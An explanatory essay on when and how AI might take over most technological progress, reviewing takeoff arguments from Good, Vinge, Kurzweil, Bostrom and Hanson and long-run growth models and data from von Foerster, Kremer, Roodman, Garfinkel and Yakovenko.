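# The handoff from human-driven to AI-driven progress, and when it might come

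## What would it mean for progress to pass from people to AI?

The handoff from human-driven to AI-driven progress is the point, or more likely the period of years, when artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do most of the work of advancing technology. So far people have done that work. Each generation used earlier inventions to make new ones, and many writers believe that technology has advanced faster and faster as a result. AI systems are also tools, but they can do some of the inventing themselves, including some of the work of improving AI. Since the 1960s, statisticians, novelists, economists and philosophers have argued about how the pace of progress would change if machines did most of the inventing.

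A common version of the idea is that human progress follows an accelerating curve until AI takes over technological advance, after which a steeper curve applies. This combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

- Human progress accelerates. This is a claim about history, and records of population and output bear on it. Growth might have sped up for thousands of years and then stopped speeding up long before anyone built an AI system. In that case AI would restart the acceleration rather than take it over.
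- The law of growth changes at the handoff. By "law" I-don't-know-how-fast talk won't do: it has to mean a rule that connects the speed of progress to whatever drives it, such as the number of researchers. If AI systems merely add to that number, the old rule may go on holding with larger figures in it.
- Growth after the handoff is faster. A single step up from 3 per cent a year to 6 would make this true without any acceleration. It could also turn out false after a complete handoff, if AI did all the research and some slower activity, such as building factories, set the pace.

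### What could pass, and in which field

Machines have done research tasks for decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2004) pointed out in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but that by the time he was writing, computers worked out many details of the next generation's design. More recently, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) noted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and a faster way to multiply matrices, and that it now helps write the code of new AI systems. These examples don't amount to a handoff, because people can pass many tasks to machines and still account for most of the progress.

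The share of tasks AI does can differ widely from its effect on results. Suppose a laboratory's staff hand four-fifths of their tasks to AI, but those tasks were short and used to fill only a fifth of their working time. AI then does most of the work by a count of tasks, yet the laboratory would slow down by only a fifth without it. The effect on results is closer to what people care about, but that measure has a flaw too. Where AI and people each do something the other cannot, removing either stops everything, so both can be credited with most of the advance. The word "most" in the definition of the handoff is therefore imprecise, and two observers could disagree about whether the handoff has happened in the same laboratory.

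Deciding what to pursue is another separate matter. A company could leave every experiment to AI and still choose which diseases to study or which products to build. It could also lose that choice gradually by approving proposals that nobody on the staff understands well enough to refuse. This report uses "handoff" on its own to mean a handoff of the work, regardless of who chooses its direction.

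The handoff could also come at different times in different fields. AI research is the obvious place for an early one, because so much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI's part in this work, whether people still do almost all of the research, AI does all of it, or the split is somewhere in between. A handoff across all of science and technology would be a much larger event, since it would include drug trials, particle physics and bridge design. The smaller event might lead to the larger one, because better AI can then be used in chemistry or engineering. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers that wider effect and warns that the world would have to deal with a series of new problems far faster than human institutions normally work. But AI software could improve very quickly for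 some years while medicine advanced at its old speed, so forecasters have to specify whether "faster growth" means growth in AI capability or in gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

### Linear, exponential and faster

Ord derives the main types of growth from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the level of technology (in Ord's paper, the capability of an AI system), dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly the current level affects that speed.

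When r = 0, there is no feedback, and the quantity grows linearly, by the same amount every year. When r = 1, the speed of growth is proportional to the quantity. This gives exponential growth, in which the quantity grows by the same percentage every year and so has a constant doubling time. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When r is greater than 1, the percentage rises as the quantity grows. The result is hyperbolic growth, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

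The table compares a quantity that grows exponentially, doubling every 20 years, with one that grows hyperbolically. The hyperbolic quantity also takes 20 years to double the first time, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Size (starting from 1) | Year reached if it doubles every 20 years | Year reached if the doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
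| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 38.75 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |

(A linear quantity that gained one unit every 20 years would need 20,460 years to get to 1,024.)

The waits in the right-hand column are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and so on, and their total stays below 40 years however many are added. The smooth curve through these points is 40/(40 − t), where t is the year, and it solves Ord's equation with r = 2. Its growth rate is 2.5 per cent a year at the start, 10 per cent at size 4 and 80 per cent at size 32, while the exponential quantity grows at about 3.5 per cent a year throughout.

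For the first 20 years, though, the two curves never differ by more than about 6 per cent. They follow very different paths afterwards, but anyone with only rough data from those first 20 years would struggle to tell them apart.

Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, and it need not end in a singularity. Suppose the doublings take 20 years, then 10, then 6⅔, then 5, so that the nth takes 20/n years. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. Ten doublings take about 59 years and a hundred take about 104. An equation that Ord discusses, dA/dt = A × log(A), produces roughly this pattern. Economists' models usually raise A to a power, as in the first equation, and Ord shows that this choice alone gives every super-exponential curve a singularity.

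Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a formula has a singularity at some date, it must stop fitting before that date. It can still be useful until then, just as biologists find exponentials useful even though exponential growth in nature eventually flattens out. A hyperbola might fit only briefly and still cover a huge range. In the table, the climb from 32 to 1,024 takes a little over a year.

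### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an explosive handoff its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

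The repetition that makes this an explosion is only implicit in Good's text. The philosopher David Chalmers makes it explicit in *The Singularity*, where each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. If each generation's improvement were half the size of the previous one, the gains would run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the total would never pass 2. Good's premises establish the direction of change but not the size of the steps or the time between them, and an explosion depends on both.

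Good also set a higher standard than a handoff requires. AI systems no better than a competent human researcher could do most of the world's research if there were enough of them. Ord observes that AI takes this route in several recent models, increasing its own workforce by making itself cheaper to run. He suggests "labour explosion" as the more accurate name.

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put the point in terms of what drives progress. Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and he argued that progress would be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence was behind it. His best evidence was an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can try things out on them. People can run through the possibilities in their heads, and solve many problems thousands of times faster. On this view one handoff has already happened,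 from natural selection to human thought, and machines that ran the same mental trials at far higher speed would bring about another. (Vinge did not insist on AI. He thought that computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain might do it too.)

Vinge called the event a singularity, by which he meant a turning point in history rather than a date in a formula, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is the boldest version of the claim that the law of growth changes. It is also hard to test, because without any models we can't work out how fast the new growth would be. Vinge was more definite about what would happen without a handoff. If people failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, he expected improvements in hardware to level off.

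Kurzweil (2001) also uses the word "Singularity", but in nearly the opposite sense, to mean the period when progress is so fast that people without enhancement can no longer follow it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* treats biological evolution and technology as one process in which every stage supplies the tools for the next, so the pace keeps rising. When a particular method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another replaces it. As evidence, Kurzweil cites the speed of computers per dollar, which by his estimate doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He describes the growth as doubly exponential, which is super-exponential but has no mathematical singularity, and he states explicitly that growth rates stay finite.

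In the 2004 essay, Kurzweil came nearer than the other early authors to describing the handoff itself. He wrote that technology's tendency to build on itself will continue to accelerate "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". He expects progress to follow the same curve before and after the handoff. He also expects people to merge with their technology, and he counts the result as human civilisation, so he doesn't describe a clean transfer from people to machines. His figures do show a shrinking doubling time for computing, but that is only one product. He extends the pattern to technology as a whole using his estimates of how long each "paradigm shift" took, and there is no agreed unit for counting those shifts.

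### Bostrom's crossover and Hanson's objection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He used the term "crossover" for the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work of others.

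The ratio is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how its two parts behave. A few simple assumptions give the phrase "the law of growth changes" a precise meaning. Suppose recalcitrance stays constant. Before the crossover, the effort comes from outside, and if that effort is steady, intelligence grows linearly. Well past the crossover, nearly all the effort comes from the system and grows in proportion to its intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially. In Ord's equation, r has gone from 0 to 1. If recalcitrance also fell in inverse proportion to intelligence, r would be 2, as in the right-hand column of the table. If it rose in proportion to intelligence instead, r would be 0, and a system responsible for all of its own improvement would still improve only linearly.

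Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably be low around the human level. A project could buy more hardware, for instance, or let its system read the whole internet. He thought going from human-level AI to radical superintelligence would likely take between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out decades. At least one of his sources of quick gains has probably gone already, because developers now train their systems on much of the internet's text long before those systems match people at research.

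Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already debated the possibility of a sudden takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). When Bostrom's book appeared, Hanson objected that a single project could hardly do what the crossover required. He saw intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, which depends on a great many separate skills. Innovation is one of those tasks and draws on many of those skills. To outgrow the world, he argued, a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else is already trying to innovate. Better software helps make better software, but it also helps outsiders. A project that kept its advances secret would deny them to competitors, but it would also give up the income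 it needed to grow. Hanson compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and imagined a lone blacksmith creating it.

Bostrom's chart of the takeoff adds to the difficulty because it shows the abilities of the rest of humanity as a flat line at their present level. If the rest of the world also improves, partly by using the project's products, it will contribute more and the crossover will come later.

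This is a strong objection to the idea that a small project could overtake the world in weeks. It is not an objection to the handoff itself, and Hanson did not intend it as one. He expected machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and he accepted that they might greatly raise the growth rate of the whole economy. If AI systems spread across hundreds of companies and universities together came to do most of the research, the handoff would have taken place, even if no single system had reached its crossover because each still depended on the others.

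A crossover within one project has to rival only the part of the world's output that helps to improve AI. That part is small, but it includes chips, the factories that make them, electricity, published research and customers' money. A company whose AI came up with all of its research ideas would still get most of these from outside.

Hanson made an exception for computer emulations of human brains, which he could imagine bringing a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works is not very useful. AI systems that do research might have a similar threshold. A small improvement could free a great deal of labour at once if it meant that a person no longer had to stand by for the one point in every project where the system gets stuck. The handoff would then be abrupt where it happened, even if no single project ever outpaced the rest of the world.

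## Has human progress been speeding up for thousands of years?

The idea that AI will take over a long acceleration from humans assumes that human progress has been speeding up. No direct record of technological progress goes back thousands of years, so researchers estimate it from the number of people alive or the value of what they produced. Until about 1800, these two measures moved roughly together, because most people lived barely above subsistence and a bigger economy mostly meant more people.

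### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and one formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

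N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The exponent is so close to 1 that dropping it changes little. Without it, the population at any date takes about half the remaining time to double, which was 200 years in 1627 and 50 years in 1927. The world's population actually grew from about 2 billion to 4 billion in the 47 years after 1927. The simplified formula matches Ord's equation, dA/dt = k × A^r, with r = 2.

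The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected social or biological limits to keep the population within bounds. The population stopped following the curve long before the predicted date.

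The formula's fit to the past is harder to dismiss. The paper estimates that, with the same formula and the evidence available in their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth because animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster's group suggested that people are different because they can communicate. They proposed, without explaining the mechanism further, that a large population can act as a coalition against nature, so extra members might make life easier for everyone.

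The economist Michael Kremer presented a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), along with population estimates that reach back a million years. The model combines Thomas Malthus's view that population grows until food runs short with the view that more people come up with more ideas. A simple version has four steps.

1. Farming needs land, and there is only so much of it, so twice as many people produce less than twice as much food. Suppose total output is A × P^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and P is the population. Output per person is then A / P^(1/3).
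2. When output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until output per person has fallen back. A / P^(1/3) therefore stays roughly constant, which makes P proportional to A³. An improvement of 1 per cent in technology ends up feeding about 3 per cent more people, none of them any richer.
3. Everyone is equally likely to think of an improvement, and everyone else can copy it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people: (dA/dt)/A = g × P, where g is a constant.
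4. Since P is proportional to A³, population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. That gives (dP/dt)/P = 3g × P.

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the population follows von Foerster's hyperbola. Replacing 2/3 with another fraction below 1 would change the 3 but not the shape of the curve.

Step 3 looks like the weakest. It assumes that the millionth idea is as easy to find as the first, and that two people never waste time on the same one. Economists relax both assumptions with a more general idea production function, an equation for the rate of new discoveries:

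(dA/dt)/A = g × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is research labour, which in Kremer's model is the whole population. The exponent λ measures the return to adding researchers at one time, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Kremer's basic case has λ = 1 and β = 0. In general, with A proportional to P^(1/3), the population's growth rate rises with P to the power λ − β/3. If λ and β are both 1, the power is 2/3, and growth still heads for a singularity. Growth slows to exponential only when β reaches three times λ. Kremer's acceleration can therefore continue even as ideas get much harder to find, as long as better technology keeps increasing the population.

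Kremer checked the model against his long population series and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population. He also tested it on several regions that were cut off from each other about 10,000 years ago, when the last ice age ended and rising seas covered the land bridges between them. Their inhabitants had started with fairly similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology and, as a result, denser populations.

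By about 1500, when European ships reconnected them, the regions ranked as the model predicts. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and, by the estimates Kremer used, about five people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and farming, with about one person for every three square kilometres. Australians were hunter-gatherers, with about one person for every forty square kilometres. Tasmanians lacked tools that mainland Australians had, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, the people stranded by the sea had died out.

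This is good evidence that size helps, and it is independent of the data that suggested the idea. But there are only five cases, and they differ in more than size. For example, Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. And because the test compares the regions only at the end, it can't show whether each one sped up smoothly, in jumps, or only early on.

### Roodman's random histories

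David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, carried out the most careful modern version of the exercise in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He switched from population to gross world product, which he considered a better guide to the world's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total (in 1990 dollars). It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

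At the core of the model, the growth rate equals s × Y^B, where Y is gross world product and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B = 0 and matches Kremer's result if B = 1. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55. Since 2^0.55 is 1.46, the economy grows about 46 per cent faster each time output doubles, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Growth accelerates more gently than in von Foerster's curve, but it still reaches a singularity after a little over three times the length of the first doubling.

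Roodman added chance. Earlier authors drew a smooth curve and treated the Black Death or the fall of Rome as errors around it, after which growth returned to the curve. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy, which then affects all later growth, so a plague delays everything that comes after it and a lucky early invention brings everything forward. To model this, he used stochastic calculus, the branch of mathematics that finance theorists use for share prices.

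He then ran the fitted model from 10,000 BCE ten thousand times. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories, so the model produces histories like ours, but the runs vary widely. In one batch of twenty, one economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. The median explosion date for runs starting in 10,000 BCE is 1527. For runs starting from the actual economy of 2019, it is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

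The spread in Roodman's simulations is so wide that anyone forecasting from the Bronze Age could have been wrong by thousands of years. Von Foerster calculated that even Charlemagne, who lived two millennia after most of the pharaohs, could have been wrong by 300 years. The popular version of the argument understates this uncertainty. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes economic progress as following a near-perfect straight line towards the early 21st century for all of history, so that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern techniques could have predicted the date.

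Roodman calculates that the chance of the economy never exploding, starting from 2019, is 1 in 10^69. A probability that small should make a reader suspicious of the model. It assumes the equation is right, and Roodman says explicitly that he did not include any doubt about that. The model did not do very well when he tested it. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated the following years, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 14 dates in all, each time using only earlier data. If the equation were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four dates from 1990 onwards were all low. Roodman concluded that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that his model can't fully accommodate anything as large and sudden as the industrial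 revolution.

A rougher analysis can miss this. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, plotted output against doubling time on axes that each cover many powers of ten. The group reports that the industrial revolution is almost perfectly on trend in this plot, although it calls the analysis very crude and takes no considered view. A century of growth at twice the expected rate is hard to see on such a scale.

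### What to make of a predicted infinity

Roodman thought the infinity was more than an accident of curve-fitting, because ordinary growth theory produces it too. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double each of them. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

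In Robert Solow's standard growth model of the 1950s, growth stays steady instead of exploding because technology in the model improves at a constant rate, whatever happens to output. This also means that a rich society is no better at inventing things than a poor one. When Roodman let output feed back into technology, his model economies were unstable. They either exploded or decayed, and on broadly plausible assumptions most exploded.

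Roodman still did not expect infinite output. New technology takes time to spread, and a model that includes this delay reaches very large numbers rather than infinite ones. Resources can also run out. When he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity uses up, the boom came a thousand years earlier, then depleted the resources and ended in a collapse. He took the infinity as a warning that the human economy might be unstable and could spike or plunge. If long-run patterns do continue, he thought AI was the most plausible route to another explosion. He also allowed for the simpler explanation that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future.

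### Hanson's three eras

Twenty years earlier, Robin Hanson had proposed a different pattern in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, growth was roughly exponential for very long periods, and the transitions to farming and then to industry each led to much faster exponential growth.

| Era | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
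| Foraging | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| A further era, if the pattern held | 9 to 16 days | 140 to 250 times |

An economy's growth can speed up even when each part grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing part may start too small to affect the total. Suppose farming begins as a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every 900 years, while foraging hardly changes. For most of the next 9,000 years, the total barely grows. Then farming catches up with foraging, and within a few more doublings the whole economy is growing at farming's pace, which a historian would see as a revolution.

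The industrial doubling time in the table, 6.3 years, is the pace that Hanson's fitted curve was approaching, and the world hasn't reached it. In Roodman's data, the doubling of output that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Starting from 19 years instead of 6.3, the same speed-ups would give a new era with a doubling time of four to seven weeks. Either way, the forecast extrapolates from only two ratios, which is very little data. Hanson nevertheless thought that on purely empirical grounds "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century".

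If Roodman's curve is right, the handoff to AI would put the world back on a path it had followed since the Stone Age. If Hanson is right, there is no such path, and AI would have to cause another break comparable to those caused by farming and industry.

### Guesses about the ancient world

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reported in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that most of the evidence behind the long-run curves is extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used set of historical estimates, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky," then added, "Well, not often." Even in the 1970s, Garfinkel noted, estimates of China's population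 at the time differed by as much as 15 per cent.

Von Foerster's formula gives a world population of about 95 million in the year 1. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fits a different curve to newer estimates and gives about 190 million.

An error of a factor of two there can create or remove an apparent acceleration. The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed this with some arithmetic in the discussion beneath Garfinkel's essay. Suppose the population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before that, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times. No plausible estimate allows for so much early growth, so growth must have sped up. But suppose the population only doubled between year 1 and 1500, because there were more people in year 1 than historians had thought. At that rate, it would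 have grown about 100-fold over the earlier 10,000 years, which Christiano considered far more plausible. The case for a speed-up between the invention of farming and the early modern period then mostly disappears. Christiano accepted Garfinkel's point about the data for this period but disagreed with most of Garfinkel's other conclusions.

Garfinkel's second objection was that the industrial revolution might explain the whole result. Fitting the equation with exponent B to a world that didn't grow before 1700, and then grew at a steady 2 per cent, gives a B well above zero. This is because the equation can't represent a single step, so it fits the step as a gradual acceleration. Testing whether growth was speeding up before the industrial revolution therefore requires using only data from before it.

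When Garfinkel did that, using population data up to 1700, the 95 per cent confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

That range includes exponential growth, at B = 0, and stops just short of Roodman's 0.55, so it provides little evidence for choosing between them, but it does rule out Kremer's value of 1. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, the estimate of B was above zero, but mostly because of a single data point for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

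The table sets these estimates side by side, together with one from AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a separate fit.

| Estimate | Data | B | Growth rate after the world doubles in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 1 to 1958 | 1.01 | 2.0 times as high |
| Kremer | Population over a million years | about 1 | 2 times |
| AI Impacts | Long-run world growth | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
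| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 1.46 times |
| Garfinkel | Population, to 1700 only | −0.2 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.4 times |

All the estimates that are clearly above zero use data from after 1700.

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, takes a position between the two camps. In his fit, population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then began to accelerate, but so slowly that the same curve would give only 0.8 billion people today and would not reach infinity until 3130. Around 1700 the population switched to a much steeper hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030. So growth accelerated somewhat before industry, but von Foerster's curve describes only the last three of the twenty centuries he fitted it to. The early part of Yakovenko's fit also uses reconstructed figures, and a smooth exponential in such data may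 just be the assumption somebody used to fill the gaps. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, but coal didn't matter much until the 19th century, as Garfinkel acknowledged when Christiano questioned him about it.

Archaeology can replace some of the guesswork. Researchers count the bones, charcoal deposits and other remains dated to each period, and use the counts to estimate how a region's population changed. In most of the graphs Garfinkel found, the population grew a lot in a short burst, often around the time intensive farming began in the region, and then stayed flat or fell. This looks more like Hanson's history than Kremer's. But Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for this purpose, and Christiano distrusted them because changes in how people live also affect what they leave behind.

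### Was the industrial revolution a break?

Because the numbers are so poor, Garfinkel gave a lot of weight to what historians know about how people lived. He found that most prominent economic historians treat the industrial revolution as a change in how growth works. If a larger population were the main source of new ideas, it would be odd for Britain to have produced so many of the key inventions while China, about as advanced and with something like 30 times as many people, produced few. Modern countries of similar size also grow at very different rates. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history because the two countries had different institutions.

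The sources of growth also changed. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, drained marshes and wider markets, and better machines played a small part. Before fossil fuels, nearly all the energy people used came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. This loosely limited how much anyone could make or move.

Christiano objected that a long list of differences between old and new economies doesn't explain a sudden break unless something made them all change at once. If they changed at different times, growth would accelerate gradually. He also thought Britain's lead over China was too short to matter, because in a model where random shocks shift events by 500 years or so, a Chinese industrial revolution a few centuries after the British one would be unremarkable. Garfinkel answered that China wasn't heading toward an industrial revolution. By one set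 of estimates, its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and real income per person fell by about a quarter.

I doubt that output data alone could settle this question, and the economic historian Anton Howes gave a reason for doubt in the discussion.

Even a large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because farming made up most of the economy. Technological progress could therefore have been speeding up for centuries before total output rose noticeably.

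### Roodman's reply

Roodman replied in the same discussion. His main objection was that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), when a singularity requires only that B be above zero. Rejecting B = 1 shows that Kremer's value was wrong but leaves the question in the essay's title open. Garfinkel agreed. He had started out testing B = 1 and never fully switched to testing whether B is above zero.

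Roodman also wanted modelers to specify what random deviations should look like. Otherwise any curve can fit the data, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve gets wrong. When a curve is wrong, its errors come in runs, too low for a long stretch and then too high. Kremer had checked for this, but almost nobody else had. It's a fair standard, though Roodman's own model does badly by it, with three high results in a row in the 19th century and four low ones since 1990.

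Roodman argued that Hanson's eras don't get rid of the singularity. If a new era arrived with a doubling time of days, the one after it could follow within days and double every few seconds. The eras would start closer and closer together as they approached a finite date, just as the doublings do on a smooth hyperbola. Roodman also saw no theory behind the steps from one era to the next. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that the seeds of every later revolution already existed 12,000 years ago but were too small to measure.

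He also conceded that it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are already over.

### What each side can keep

Nobody in this dispute argues that the growth rate has been constant. Growth rates in the historical record range over five orders of magnitude, by AI Impacts' count, and Garfinkel was confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. That speedup still supports the case for acceleration, as does a mechanism backed by Kremer's evidence from isolated regions. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later comment by a writer who had relied on the accelerating version, still describes that version as a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the data.

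The evidence doesn't support a single law of progress that held from the first farmers to the 20th century. The early data are too weak to establish such a law, and Roodman's best attempt to formulate one fails to predict the industrial revolution. Kremer's model also has implications that are hard to believe if we apply it to every era. Garfinkel imagined giving the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE a larger planet and as many people as there are today. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, the model implies that the hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than we do. He admitted that this stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman defended such models by arguing that their "technology" includes institutions and culture, and that more people try out more of those too.

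Even the sceptics' position leaves a substantial chance of another acceleration. Garfinkel reasoned that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a forecaster who knew nothing else should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent. He thought hyperbolic extrapolation would give a higher figure, but not a completely different one. Christiano, on the other side of the debate, claimed only that history makes another acceleration soon a matter of "maybe, maybe not".

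When to expect the next jump depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in about 12,000 years suggest that the next is several thousand years away. But Christiano thought that the time before a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, which would make doublings the right unit. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled nearly nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and it has doubled between six and seven times since. Measured in doublings, the last two centuries are almost as long as the whole farming era, and another jump could be due within a few generations.

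## Why did growth stop speeding up in the twentieth century?

Von Foerster's paper came out almost exactly when the growth rate of the world's population peaked. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) puts the peak at about 2.1 per cent a year in 1962, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts it at about 2.3 per cent in 1963. Joel Cohen told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

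For three decades the change was hard to see in the population totals. The table compares the formula from the 1960 paper with the dates when the actual population passed each billion.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| 1 October 2026 | 1,400 | 8.3 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

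In the 1970s and 1980s the formula's forecasts were too low but still more accurate than those of most demographers, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The population fell below the formula's forecasts only around 1993.

Hyperbolic growth ended in the 1960s and 1970s, but this wasn't visible in population totals for another twenty years because the real population had built up a lead over von Foerster's curve. The curve's growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left before it reaches infinity. In 1962 that rate was 1.5 per cent, and the real population was growing faster. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by about 1.7 per cent a year while the curve grew by 2.2 per cent, so the lead began to shrink.

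Yakovenko dates the departure from hyperbolic growth even later, to after 2000. That date is generous, because his fitted hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, overestimates the population by 12 per cent in 1974, 18 per cent in 1987 and about 40 per cent in 2000. He judges the fit on a graph of 1 divided by population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line but makes gaps between large populations look small.

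For the years since, he proposes a curve that bends away from infinity:

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is almost the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The curve has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falling as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. I see no reason to believe the predicted fall. Its symmetry with the rise comes from the choice of formula, and with about 75 million deaths a year, the world would shrink that much only if hardly anyone had children for three decades. The United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion people is already above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

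### Fewer children

In Kremer's model, better technology feeds more people, and more people come up with better technology. The first half of that loop stopped working.

Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that the population boomed because more children survived, not because families had many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Births fall later than deaths, so the population grows quickly in between, a pattern demographers call the demographic transition. Births also fell as families moved from farms, where children could work the land, to cities, where they were mostly an expense, and as women gained education, paid work and contraception.

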